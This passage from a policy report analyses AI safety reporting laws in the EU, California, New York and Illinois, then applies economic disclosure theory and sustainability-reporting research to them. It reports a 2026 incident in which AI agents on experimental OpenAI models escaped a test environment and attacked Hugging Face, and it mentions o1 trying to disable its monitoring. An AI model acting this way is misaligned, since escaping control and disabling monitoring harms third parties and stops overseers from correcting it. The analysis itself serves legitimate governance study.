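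The scope of the EU duty to report incidents is unclear. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Commission reads "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The code has similar wording, but neither it nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, so a developer could dispute that reading. Still, the Commission is the only enforcer, so its view of the law is hard to ignore.

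The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

### New York, Illinois and the speed of the change

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with that version, which required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, which brought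 New York's law largely into line with California's. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a "remarkably rapid" case of another state copying California.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats many of SB 53's definitions and duties word for word, but a few differences could matter. California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer approaches each subject, whereas New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles it. New York also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first.

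New York has also created a regulator, an office in its Department of Financial Services. The office will collect a disclosure statement from each large developer every two years, including the names of major owners, and will charge developers for its running costs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows the office to make rules. That power may prove to be the most important difference from SB 53, because the office could use it to specify what "in detail" means. Sustainability reporting improved, at least in theory, when the ESRS replaced a free choice of contents with set data points. No American AI law yet contains equivalent standards.

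Illinois added a requirement for outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the law is otherwise very similar to those in California and New York. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that auditors will check whether companies meet their own standards, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

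| Law | When duties begin | What the public gets | What officials get | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Training-data summary; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where necessary | Full framework, model reports and serious incidents | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
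| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework and transparency report | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk | None required, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Framework and transparency report | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk; disclosure statement | As in California |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Framework | Disclosure statement and incident reports | Yearly independent audit |

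Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws work as one standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, since a frontier developer will operate in those states anyway. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), instead see an emerging patchwork. "National standard" seems closer for the published documents, because one framework and one system card could satisfy all three laws, but incident deadlines, audits and filings will still differ.

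AI safety reporting went from voluntary to compulsory much faster than sustainability reporting did. Fourteen years separated GRI's first Guidelines from the NFRD, and another eight passed before the CSRD. SB 53 became law 16 months after companies signed the Seoul commitments. One reason is that AI legislators had far fewer companies to deal with. The CSRD covered companies in almost every industry, while few developers have both the computing power and the revenue to count as large under SB 53.

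Because AI safety reports became compulsory so quickly, legislators had little chance to learn how the voluntary documents failed. When EU legislators wrote the CSRD, they had several years of NFRD statements to learn from. California's legislators had only a handful of AI safety frameworks, most of them less than two years old, and wrote those frameworks' headings into law.

European legislators weakened their demanding sustainability laws after enacting them, whereas American AI bills lost their most demanding parts before taking effect. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The requirements that survived in California and New York were mostly duties to publish, which leading developers had already accepted.

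### The first year of SB 53

The first major test of the act involved a model that its developer had not released. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

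State officials said that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident shows why. It has four branches:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
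- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack injured nobody and evidently fell far short of the catastrophic threshold, which rules out the first three. Only the fourth is arguable. Agents that escape a test environment have clearly got around a control, but officials would also have to find that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's faster deadline would not have helped, since its act uses the same definition.

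The act also did not require a public report on the models. A transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available for a third party to use, so an experimental model that never leaves the company has no system card. The state would have received only the confidential summary of whatever assessment OpenAI had made of internal risks. A comparable sustainability rule would require a chemical company to report on the products it sold but not on what happened in its plants.

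Senator Wiener argued after the attack that Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted legislators to amend the act to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

OpenAI didn't need a new law to disclose more, since SB 53 already encourages developers to go beyond the minimum in their transparency reports. An amendment would require OpenAI's competitors to disclose more too. That is a sensible goal for a company that expects public pressure to disclose anyway, and it would be good policy if the new duties covered attacks like this one. The request shows that a developer opposed to a reporting law can change its position quickly after an accident, but it is weak evidence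 of how much disclosure OpenAI would accept in practice.

Three weeks later a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the existing law. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right, this is the type of case in which SB 53 is strongest, because an outsider can see that a promised document is missing, although only the Attorney General can act on it.

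California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs of the escape. No court has tested these claims yet.

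The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition law is much older and covers companies in every industry, and prosecutors can also use it to pursue breaches of other statutes. The choice suggests that a general ban on misleading the public may be at least as useful against safetywashing as a specialised reporting law. The two can also work together, because a reporting law that makes developers publish more about their safeguards gives prosecutors more statements to compare with the developers' conduct.

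*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest review of SB 53 so far. It treats the act as a way to collect evidence for later policy. Developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their work. The review lists basic questions that the state has yet to settle: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

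Those recommendations imply that verification is not yet in place. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services reports to review, but no specific power to inspect a developer's tests. The office's first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and it will be anonymous and aggregated. Singer also helped to write the California Report, which first proposed this approach, and contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined the office, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their criticisms carry more weight because they favour the law.

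Employees could also act as a check, but the act's special whistleblower protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces that limit to late amendments. An engineer on another team who notices a false claim in a system card must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

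Compulsory transparency nonetheless has broader support in AI than it had in climate reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank in Washington, calls transparency requirements the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules. Conservatives led much of the American opposition to ESG. If some of them prefer transparency to other forms of AI regulation, AI reporting laws may be safer than climate reporting laws, but the same preference could prevent legislators from adding anything to them.

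### Federal pre-emption and European delay

The main threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried an executive order instead, which tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned in April that both SB 53 and RAISE could conflict with that policy.

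An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. An agency would have to persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides the state's rules, or Congress would have to pass a new statute. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. Singer and colleagues were then advising the state on how to implement it, and they said the federal government was working through similar questions.

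California's legislators allowed for federal action in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The emergency services office can also let developers meet the duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. A federal law that copied SB 53 would therefore change little for the companies, but it could stop states from going further, which worries Americans for Responsible Innovation. The advocacy group says a national law should include minimum safety measures and let agencies set standards. For supporters of stronger rules, a weak federal duty that blocked state laws could be worse than no federal duty.

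The case for pre-emption differs from the case for Omnibus I. European reformers complained of the cost to thousands of mid-sized companies and their suppliers. That complaint barely applies to SB 53, which exempts small developers from its costlier duties and requires nothing from suppliers. Opponents have a stronger argument when they object to inconsistency between states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and on whom to cover.

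In November 2025, the European Commission extended its simplification programme to the AI Act. It proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI built into regulated products. As with the CSRD, the Commission wanted to postpone duties that companies had yet to face. It did not propose a similar delay for the duties on general-purpose models, which had already begun. It left the AI safety reports alone partly because their rules took effect first and covered few companies.

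Pressure on the rules may grow. In a June 2026 report, John Lidiard and colleagues at GovAI note that frontier developers have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. Voters can notice a missing product more easily than the cost of a sustainability report, so such gaps could become a strong argument for cutting the rules, whether or not reporting duties caused them.

### Measured facts and compelled opinions

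In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed California's climate laws to require companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but not to require accounts of their climate risk. The ruling matters for SB 53 because the same court hears appeals from California's federal courts. Under its reasoning, some duties in the AI laws look much safer from legal challenge than others.

Plain facts about a product are the legally safest disclosures to require. A transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and whether outside evaluators took part in the risk assessments. Test scores are almost as safe, since the share of dangerous requests that a model refused measures the developer's own product, as Scope 1 emissions measure a company's own operations. These facts and scores are also relevant to a customer's decision to use the model, which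 makes requiring them easier to defend as regulation of commercial speech.

The framework is harder to defend. The developer has to explain which capabilities could lead to catastrophe, where the thresholds lie and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. These are predictions and judgements about a disputed subject. They resemble the reports required by SB 261, which the court thought likely unconstitutional, and the required accounts of content policy that it had rejected in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

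California could reply that a framework under SB 53 describes safety procedures for a product on sale, which brings it closer to a product warning than a forecast of climate policy is. The state's interest is stronger too, because preventing mass deaths is about as compelling a purpose as a government can have. California could also point out that SB 53 lets each developer choose its thresholds and does not require anyone to call a model dangerous. That reply is weaker, because SB 261 also let companies write their own analysis, and that was not enough to defend it.

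Even so, under strict scrutiny the state would have to show that no less intrusive measure would work. Its opponents could point to the EU's code, under which developers send full reports to a regulator and publish summaries only where necessary. Confidential reporting does not force a company to speak publicly on a contested subject. The duties to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state may therefore be easier to defend than the duty to publish a framework, although they are much less useful to outside readers.

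Governments can prohibit misleading commercial speech, but SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements does not mention advertising or sales. It could cover a chief executive's essay on whether AI threatens humanity, which a court might treat as political speech. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that risk.

xAI's case concerns a different law, AB 2013. Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation, summarises it as a duty to post documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system. xAI objects that the law compels speech and would expose its trade secrets. Training data is a fact about the developer's own product, so on the free-speech question AB 2013 should be easier to defend than a safety framework. If xAI wins on that ground, SB 53 will be in serious trouble. If it loses, or wins only because of its trade secrets, the status of frameworks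 will remain open.

SB 53 has a clause that keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part. But the parts depend on each other. A transparency report must summarise the risk assessments a developer carried out under its framework. If a court struck down the duty to have a framework, developers might have nothing to summarise unless they kept one by choice.

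## Economic theory of why companies disclose some facts and hide others

Even under SB 53, developers choose most of what their safety frameworks and system cards contain. If a court struck down the act's duty to publish a framework, each developer would again decide whether to have one. Economists have modelled choices like these since about 1980, mainly for companies that sell products or shares. In the earliest models, companies publish without a legal duty because buyers treat silence as bad news. Later models explain why companies often still withhold information, and why punishing misleading reports can make them publish less.

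### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as they like but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. Suppose the seller says only that a box holds at least six. Buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number.

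The same reasoning works for a group of companies. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and investors pay what they expect each company to be worth. If every company stays silent, investors value each at 50, so those above 50 disclose their quality. The companies still silent now average 25, so those above 25 disclose too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only the very worst have nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

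Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, provided that the buyer can detect when the salesman withholds something. He also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, a developer that ran 40 safety tests but had room for 10 would report its 10 best results. A reader would need to know that there were 30 others to infer that they were no better than the worst of those 10. Milgrom suggested modelling the harder case, in which the buyer does not know how many facts the salesman has, but left it to others.

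There is some historical evidence that unravelling happens. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) studies American streetcar companies in the 1890s, when no law required them to publish their earnings. In March 1895 a financial newspaper launched a quarterly supplement that printed the earnings of any streetcar company willing to supply them. About 75% of the companies disclosed in the first issue, and almost all did by the eighth, in November 1896. Among the companies that initially held out, the better performers tended to disclose first, as the theory predicts.

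Bourveau and colleagues attribute the delay to managers who had not yet worked out how investors would interpret silence. A manager who expects other companies to disclose at random will publish only an above-average result (a score over 50 in the example above). A manager who expects the others to reason that way will publish anything over 25. Managers seem to have learned to take this reasoning further with each issue.

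Conditions in the streetcar industry were unusually favourable to disclosure. Investors knew that every company had earnings figures, the newspaper's subscribers paid for publication, and its editors worked hard to get accurate numbers. The episode is good evidence that unravelling can happen when outsiders know what information a company has and the company can publish it credibly at little cost. It is weak evidence about industries where any of those conditions is missing.

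### When publishing is expensive or ignorance is plausible

Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, in which unravelling stops because disclosure has a cost. Suppose that publishing costs a company 10, and call the quality of a company that is indifferent between publishing and silence T. If it publishes, it keeps T − 10. If it stays silent, investors give it the average value of the silent companies, which is T/2 because their quality runs evenly from 0 to T. Setting the two equal gives

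T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20.

Companies with quality below 20 don't publish, and investors value them at 10. A company of quality 15 would be worth only 5 after paying the publishing cost of 10, so it accepts being undervalued. In this example, the threshold for publishing is always twice the cost, and at a cost of 50 no company publishes.

Disclosure can be costly even when a report is cheap to write, because it can inform competitors. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, stresses this cost, which depends on what the company reveals. Revealing strong demand for a product that others could also make attracts competitors, while revealing a lead that they can't copy may deter them. AI developers face the problem of attracting competitors when they describe a training method or a new safeguard in enough detail for readers to judge it. A common template would make reports cheaper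 to write, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of informing competitors.

Smith also shows that companies as a group lose from this arrangement. Investors value companies at 50 on average with or without disclosure, but 80% of companies pay 10 to publish, an average cost of 8 per company. Companies would do better on average if they could commit in advance not to disclose. They therefore share an interest in weak reporting norms, even when the public could use the information to avoid harm.

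A second model explains why managers withhold information even when publishing it is free. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers facts that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In the model, managers can withhold these facts because outsiders cannot be sure that a manager knows anything, and a manager who knows nothing cannot prove it.

Take 200 companies, of which 100 have no information about their own quality. Those 100 must stay silent, and their average quality is 50. The other 100 know their quality, which again runs evenly from 0 to 100, so T of them fall below the threshold and hide their results. Their average is T/2. Investors cannot distinguish the two kinds of silent company, so they value each one at the average of the whole silent group. A company exactly at the threshold is worth the same whether it publishes or not,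 which means that

T = (100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T).

Multiplying out gives T² + 200T = 10,000, so T is about 41. An informed company with a score of 5 can stay silent and be valued at about 41, because outsiders cannot tell it from an uninformed one. If outsiders thought there was only a 10% chance that a company had no information, the threshold would fall to about 24. Better evidence that companies know their results therefore leads them to disclose more bad results, even when the law does not require it.

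Smith suggests using Verrecchia's model where managers clearly have the information, as with the profits of each division, and Dye's where outsiders can't tell whether managers have it, as with the results of a drug trial. But managers publish bad news more often than either kind of model predicts, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over news they held back. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) notes that companies disclose negative environmental information as well as positive. The same motives could explain some of the admissions in the 2025 system cards.

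### Greenwashing under threat of audit

To greenwash, a company needs at least two facts, one to publish and one to hide. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, give the example of Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment although only 3 of its 26 cruise ships had it. They built what they believed was the first economic model of greenwashing.

The company in the model has two activities, and each succeeds or fails environmentally. Outsiders know the probability of success, which amounts to the company's reputation. The manager may or may not know each outcome when the company reports. The manager wants the highest possible share price and can withhold facts but cannot lie. A manager who knows only of successes reports them, and one who knows only of failures says nothing.

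The difficult case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. The manager can report both (full disclosure), report only the success (partial disclosure, which Lyon and Maxwell call greenwashing), or say nothing. If the company reports only a success, an activist investigates and has some chance of proving that the company hid a failure. If the activist proves it, the activist imposes a penalty, such as a boycott.

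In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist punishes companies for claiming a success while hiding a failure, but not for failure itself or for silence. They chose this rule because it matches how campaigners behave. For example, activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg denounced BP for greenwashing because it had advertised its work on global warming. Exxon attracted less of their attention, although it had long been one of the loudest sceptics of climate change.

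Suppose investors' beliefs stay fixed, and the company with a mixed record is worth 70 if it reports only the success, 55 if it says nothing and 50 if it reports both the success and the failure. If it greenwashes, the activist has a 0.2 chance of catching it. A penalty of 50 lowers the expected value of greenwashing from 70 to 60, so greenwashing is still the company's best choice. A penalty of 150 lowers it to 40, so the company says nothing instead, and the public no longer learns about the success either. Any penalty above 75 has this effect. No penalty on greenwashing, however large, would make this company report both, because it can avoid the penalty by saying nothing, which is worth more to it than openness.

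If investors thought less of the company, its silence might be worth only 30. With the other figures unchanged, the penalty of 150 would then lead it to publish everything.

In the full model, investors anticipate the company's choice, so these values change with its reputation. When penalties are low, a company with a poor reputation and a mixed record discloses fully. Investors already expect failures, so admitting one does little harm, and reporting the success improves their view of the company. A company with a middling reputation greenwashes because it gains from reporting the success and would lose from admitting the failure. A company with an excellent reputation stays silent because investors already assume that it succeeds, and admitting a failure would hurt it.

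Heavier penalties shrink the range of companies that greenwash. Once the expected penalty equals the difference in value between a success and a failure, no company greenwashes, and each one either publishes everything or says nothing. For a company with a mixed record, the choice depends on r, the chance that an activity succeeds, and θ, the chance that the manager has learned its outcome. The company publishes everything when r is below 1/(2 − θ) and says nothing when r is above it.

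Whether a company discloses a mixed record depends on θ. Suppose a company has two activities, each with a 75% chance of success, and that a success is worth 50 and a failure nothing. If one succeeds and the other fails, disclosing both results gives the company a value of 50. If managers learn half of their outcomes, investors can believe that a silent company doesn't know its results. They value it at about 58, so the company stays silent. If managers learn 90% of their outcomes, investors suspect that a silent company is hiding a failure. They would value it at only about 23, so the company publishes both results.

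Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for public policies that encourage environmental management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to measure its environmental effects. They assume that a company with such a system can no longer claim not to know its effects, so a company in the model has no incentive to install one. They do not assume that these systems reduce pollution.

The model assumes the activist follows a fixed rule, so it cannot predict when campaigners would find an audit worth their effort. It is also hard to estimate how often greenwashers get caught. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases. The paper uses the term "greenhushing", meaning deliberate silence about environmental effects, for the response that Lyon and Maxwell predicted.

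### Whether good or bad performers report more

Readers often take a long report as a sign of good performance. Signalling theory supports them, and legitimacy theory suggests the opposite.

According to legitimacy theory, a company depends on public approval and publishes more when its record threatens that approval. Poor performers should therefore report more than good ones. Lyon and Maxwell cite Dennis Patten's study of oil companies after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. On average, the major companies doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Exxon had little choice, but companies that had not caused the spill also wrote more.

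This theory predicts how much a company will write, but not how candid it will be. A company defending its reputation can write at length about its least harmful effects. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) describes this kind of selective disclosure as a symbolic strategy.

Signalling theory assumes that good performers want to stand out. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that many economists think private information is credible only when a costly signal accompanies it. The economist Michael Spence had shown in the 1970s that the signal must cost good performers less than bad ones. Suppose investors and customers reward a developer with 30 for passing a demanding outside test. A developer with strong safeguards can pass at a cost of 10, while one with weak safeguards would have to spend 40 on repairs and delays. Only the strong developer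 takes the test, so readers can infer from a pass that its safeguards are strong. If the signal were a well-written safety essay that cost either developer 1, both would publish one and readers could not use it to tell them apart.

Wen and Guo (2026) apply this argument to AI washing in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*. They argue that generative AI has made sophisticated corporate text almost equally easy for everyone to produce, so readers can no longer use it to tell real capabilities from invented ones. The argument applies at least as well to the prose in AI safety reports. It does not apply to results that outsiders can check, because a weak developer cannot produce good results just by writing well.

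The theories predict different behaviour from AI developers. If legitimacy theory is right, the developers under the most criticism should write the most about safety, and all developers should write more after one of them has an accident. Signalling theory predicts that the developers with the best safeguards will publish the most, especially evidence that a weaker competitor could not easily match. Lyon and Maxwell's model implies that once critics start punishing omissions, a trusted developer with mixed results may disclose less than a distrusted one.

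The length of a system card therefore doesn't tell us whether its developer is careful. Even in environmental reporting, researchers have found support for both legitimacy theory and signalling theory, and Lyon and Maxwell think differences in activist pressure may explain the conflict. A better test for AI is what developers add to their reports under pressure. More general assurances would fit legitimacy theory, while more results that outsiders can check would fit signalling. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 after its agents attacked Hugging Face looks more like a defence of legitimacy, because OpenAI disclosed nothing about its safeguards in the request.

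### How well the assumptions fit AI

Unravelling requires outsiders to know that a developer has a result to disclose. They know this about assessments that a safety framework promises, which is how the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving some out. Tests that no framework mentions are closer to the situation Dye described, because a reader cannot tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result.

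One modest remedy, based on Dye's model, is to require developers to list every test they ran, even if they don't publish the results. Readers would then see a withheld result as a sign of bad news, although a developer might respond by running fewer tests.

Competitors' disclosures can also reduce doubt about whether a company has information to report. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. OpenAI's report that o1 sometimes tried to disable its monitoring could have had a similar effect. It showed that a developer could test for this behavior, which made it harder for other developers to claim they didn't know about it in their own models.

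Outsiders can verify only some of what developers publish. In Grossman's example, a doctor can prove where they went to medical school, but nobody can check the claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". System cards contain both kinds of claim. Other researchers can often rerun a public test on a released model, but they usually cannot repeat tests on a version without safeguards or check a conclusion that the overall risk is low. SB 53's ban on false statements partly makes up for this, but its good-faith exemption gives developers room to make optimistic claims.

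Grossman's second solution, for qualities that buyers can't verify, was a warranty. Buyers may not be able to judge how well a car was built, but they can see when it breaks down, so a guarantee against breakdowns can replace claims about construction. Buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for specified harms. Its promise would be credible for moderate losses, but no developer could pay for the worst catastrophes its safety framework is supposed to prevent.

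The models also assume that everyone agrees which news is good. A high score on a test of hacking ability worries the public, but it may impress investors and customers who want a capable model. Developers might therefore be more willing to publish evidence of dangerous capabilities than evidence of weak safeguards. Google's disclosure that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks may have been less damaging than it looked. Customers also may not reward a developer for disclosing news, whatever they think of it.

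Bad news about safeguards can also be dangerous to publish, because a detailed account of how users got round them would help other people do the same. Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that it treats the cost of disclosure as the same for every company. The criticism matters for AI because the developers with the weakest safeguards have the strongest security reasons for redacting their reports. Readers can't easily tell a necessary redaction from a convenient one, so companies with embarrassing results have another way to hide them.

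The weakest assumption for AI is that someone punishes omissions heavily enough to matter. Journalists and watchdog groups can embarrass a developer but cannot fine it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer had a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $200,000, which is less than 0.04% of revenue for a large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in revenue. A misleading report would be profitable if the improvement to the company's image were worth more than the expected fine. In Europe, the same 20% chance would mean an expected fine of up to $120 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. But the European duties mostly concern what developers tell officials, so the fines do less to deter omissions from public reports.

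Penalties for omission also affect how much outside evaluators can add to what readers learn. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers several informed parties reporting to the same reader. Under some conditions, each party discloses more when the others do if concealment is costly, but less if disclosure is costly. In the second case, an additional source can leave the reader worse off. A developer that faces no penalty for omissions may therefore respond to an evaluator's published findings by publishing less itself.

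Unlike the activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model, laws such as SB 53 also punish silence. Anyone can see that a required report is missing, so even a small fine can work. In the earlier example, a guaranteed fine of 10 for publishing nothing would reduce the value of silence from 55 to 45. With the penalty of 150, greenwashing is worth 40, so full disclosure, worth 50, would become the best choice.

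With the weaker penalty of 50, greenwashing is worth 60 and remains the best choice. A company that would have stayed silent could also switch to greenwashing, because the fine makes silence less attractive. A duty to publish can therefore increase selective disclosure if nobody checks the contents. The omissions that EU legislators found in NFRD statements are consistent with this. SB 53 also leaves the contents unchecked. The Illinois audits will only partly solve this problem, because they may not reveal an unfavourable result that the developer's own framework never required it to publish.

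## What the reports contain and leave out

Economic models predict that companies will publish information outsiders would notice was missing and withhold much of what outsiders cannot check. Until recently, nobody could test this on more than a few hundred reports because reading them by hand was too expensive. Researchers now use language models to read thousands, and their findings on sustainability reports mostly fit the prediction. AI safety reports are newer and less studied. Many have similar gaps, but some also contain findings that embarrass the company that published them.

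### How American sustainability reports changed

In *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 15,000 documents from over 2,100 listed American companies, covering 1998 to 2023. There is no agreed standard for a good sustainability report, so they based their automated measures on common complaints. They measured how specific the sentences were, how much quantitative evidence they gave, how many were promotional and how many reported bad news about the company. They also counted tables and figures.

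Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* describes a study that measures promotional language, or "fluff", as the share of all sentences that are vague or meaningless. The researchers based the category on puffery, the legal term for sales talk too vague for anyone to rely on. A sentence saying that a company aims to lead its industry counts as fluff, but one giving the fall in a factory's water use last year does not.

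After 2015, many more companies published sustainability reports and adopted reporting frameworks. The reports grew longer, but on average they became less specific and less quantitative, and contained more filler. Newcomers with thin reports account for part of the change, but reports from companies that had been reporting for years also became less specific and less quantitative.

Companies with long experience of reporting write more concrete reports and admit more bad news, mostly because the companies that started early were better reporters to begin with. As Kim explains in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*, most of the difference disappears when the researchers follow the same company over time. Companies improve mainly in their first few years of reporting, when their reports come to have less fluff, more tables and slightly more specific content.

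The frameworks did not clearly improve the reports either. The researchers compared companies that had adopted a framework with companies that had not yet done so. GRI adopters used more tables, but a smaller share of their text was quantitative. SASB adopters wrote less fluff but also gave proportionately fewer numbers. TCFD adopters did best, with less fluff and more bad news. These differences may reflect which companies chose each framework rather than the framework's effect. In 2022, more than 80% of the reports that followed GRI also followed SASB, although the two have different readers and different tests of materiality. Kim thinks companies may be collecting frameworks as credentials.

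She explains the whole pattern with the lawyers' distinction between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Whether a company has published a report or named a framework is a yes-or-no question. Silence is obvious and does some harm to the company's reputation, so voluntary pressure quickly got most companies to comply. Whether a report is specific or frank enough is a matter of judgement, and critics who disagree about what a good report looks like have little basis for criticising a bad one. In the terms of Grossman's model, unravelling led companies to publish reports but did not make those reports specific or frank.

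Maximilian Müller, an accounting scholar at the University of Cologne, offered Trellis a more charitable reading. A company that discloses more has to explain more methods and assumptions, so its text can grow faster than its data. Suppose a report grows from 200 sentences to 600, and the number of sentences with figures grows from 60 to 120. The quantitative share falls from 30% to 20%, even though twice as many sentences contain figures. The growing number of tables also supports this reading, since a count of sentences could miss numbers that a company has moved into a table. Müller's argument explains the rise in fluff less well, because a paragraph on how a company estimated its emissions is not promotional.

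*Assessing corporate sustainability with large language models* (Forster, Keil and colleagues, 2026) searched the reports of Europe's 600 largest listed companies for 501 indicators taken from the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. The average company disclosed 117.8 of them in 2014 and 179.7 in 2023. Disclosure of climate indicators more than doubled over the same period.

The two studies are compatible, since one measures the share of a report that is concrete and the other counts facts. They also cover companies under different laws. The American companies were mostly reporting by choice, whereas the NFRD had applied to many of the European companies since 2017. That may be why the European companies disclosed more, although Forster and colleagues make no claim about causes. The CSRD did not contribute directly, because the sample ends before it took effect, as LMU Munich's *Sustainability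 reports* (2026) points out.

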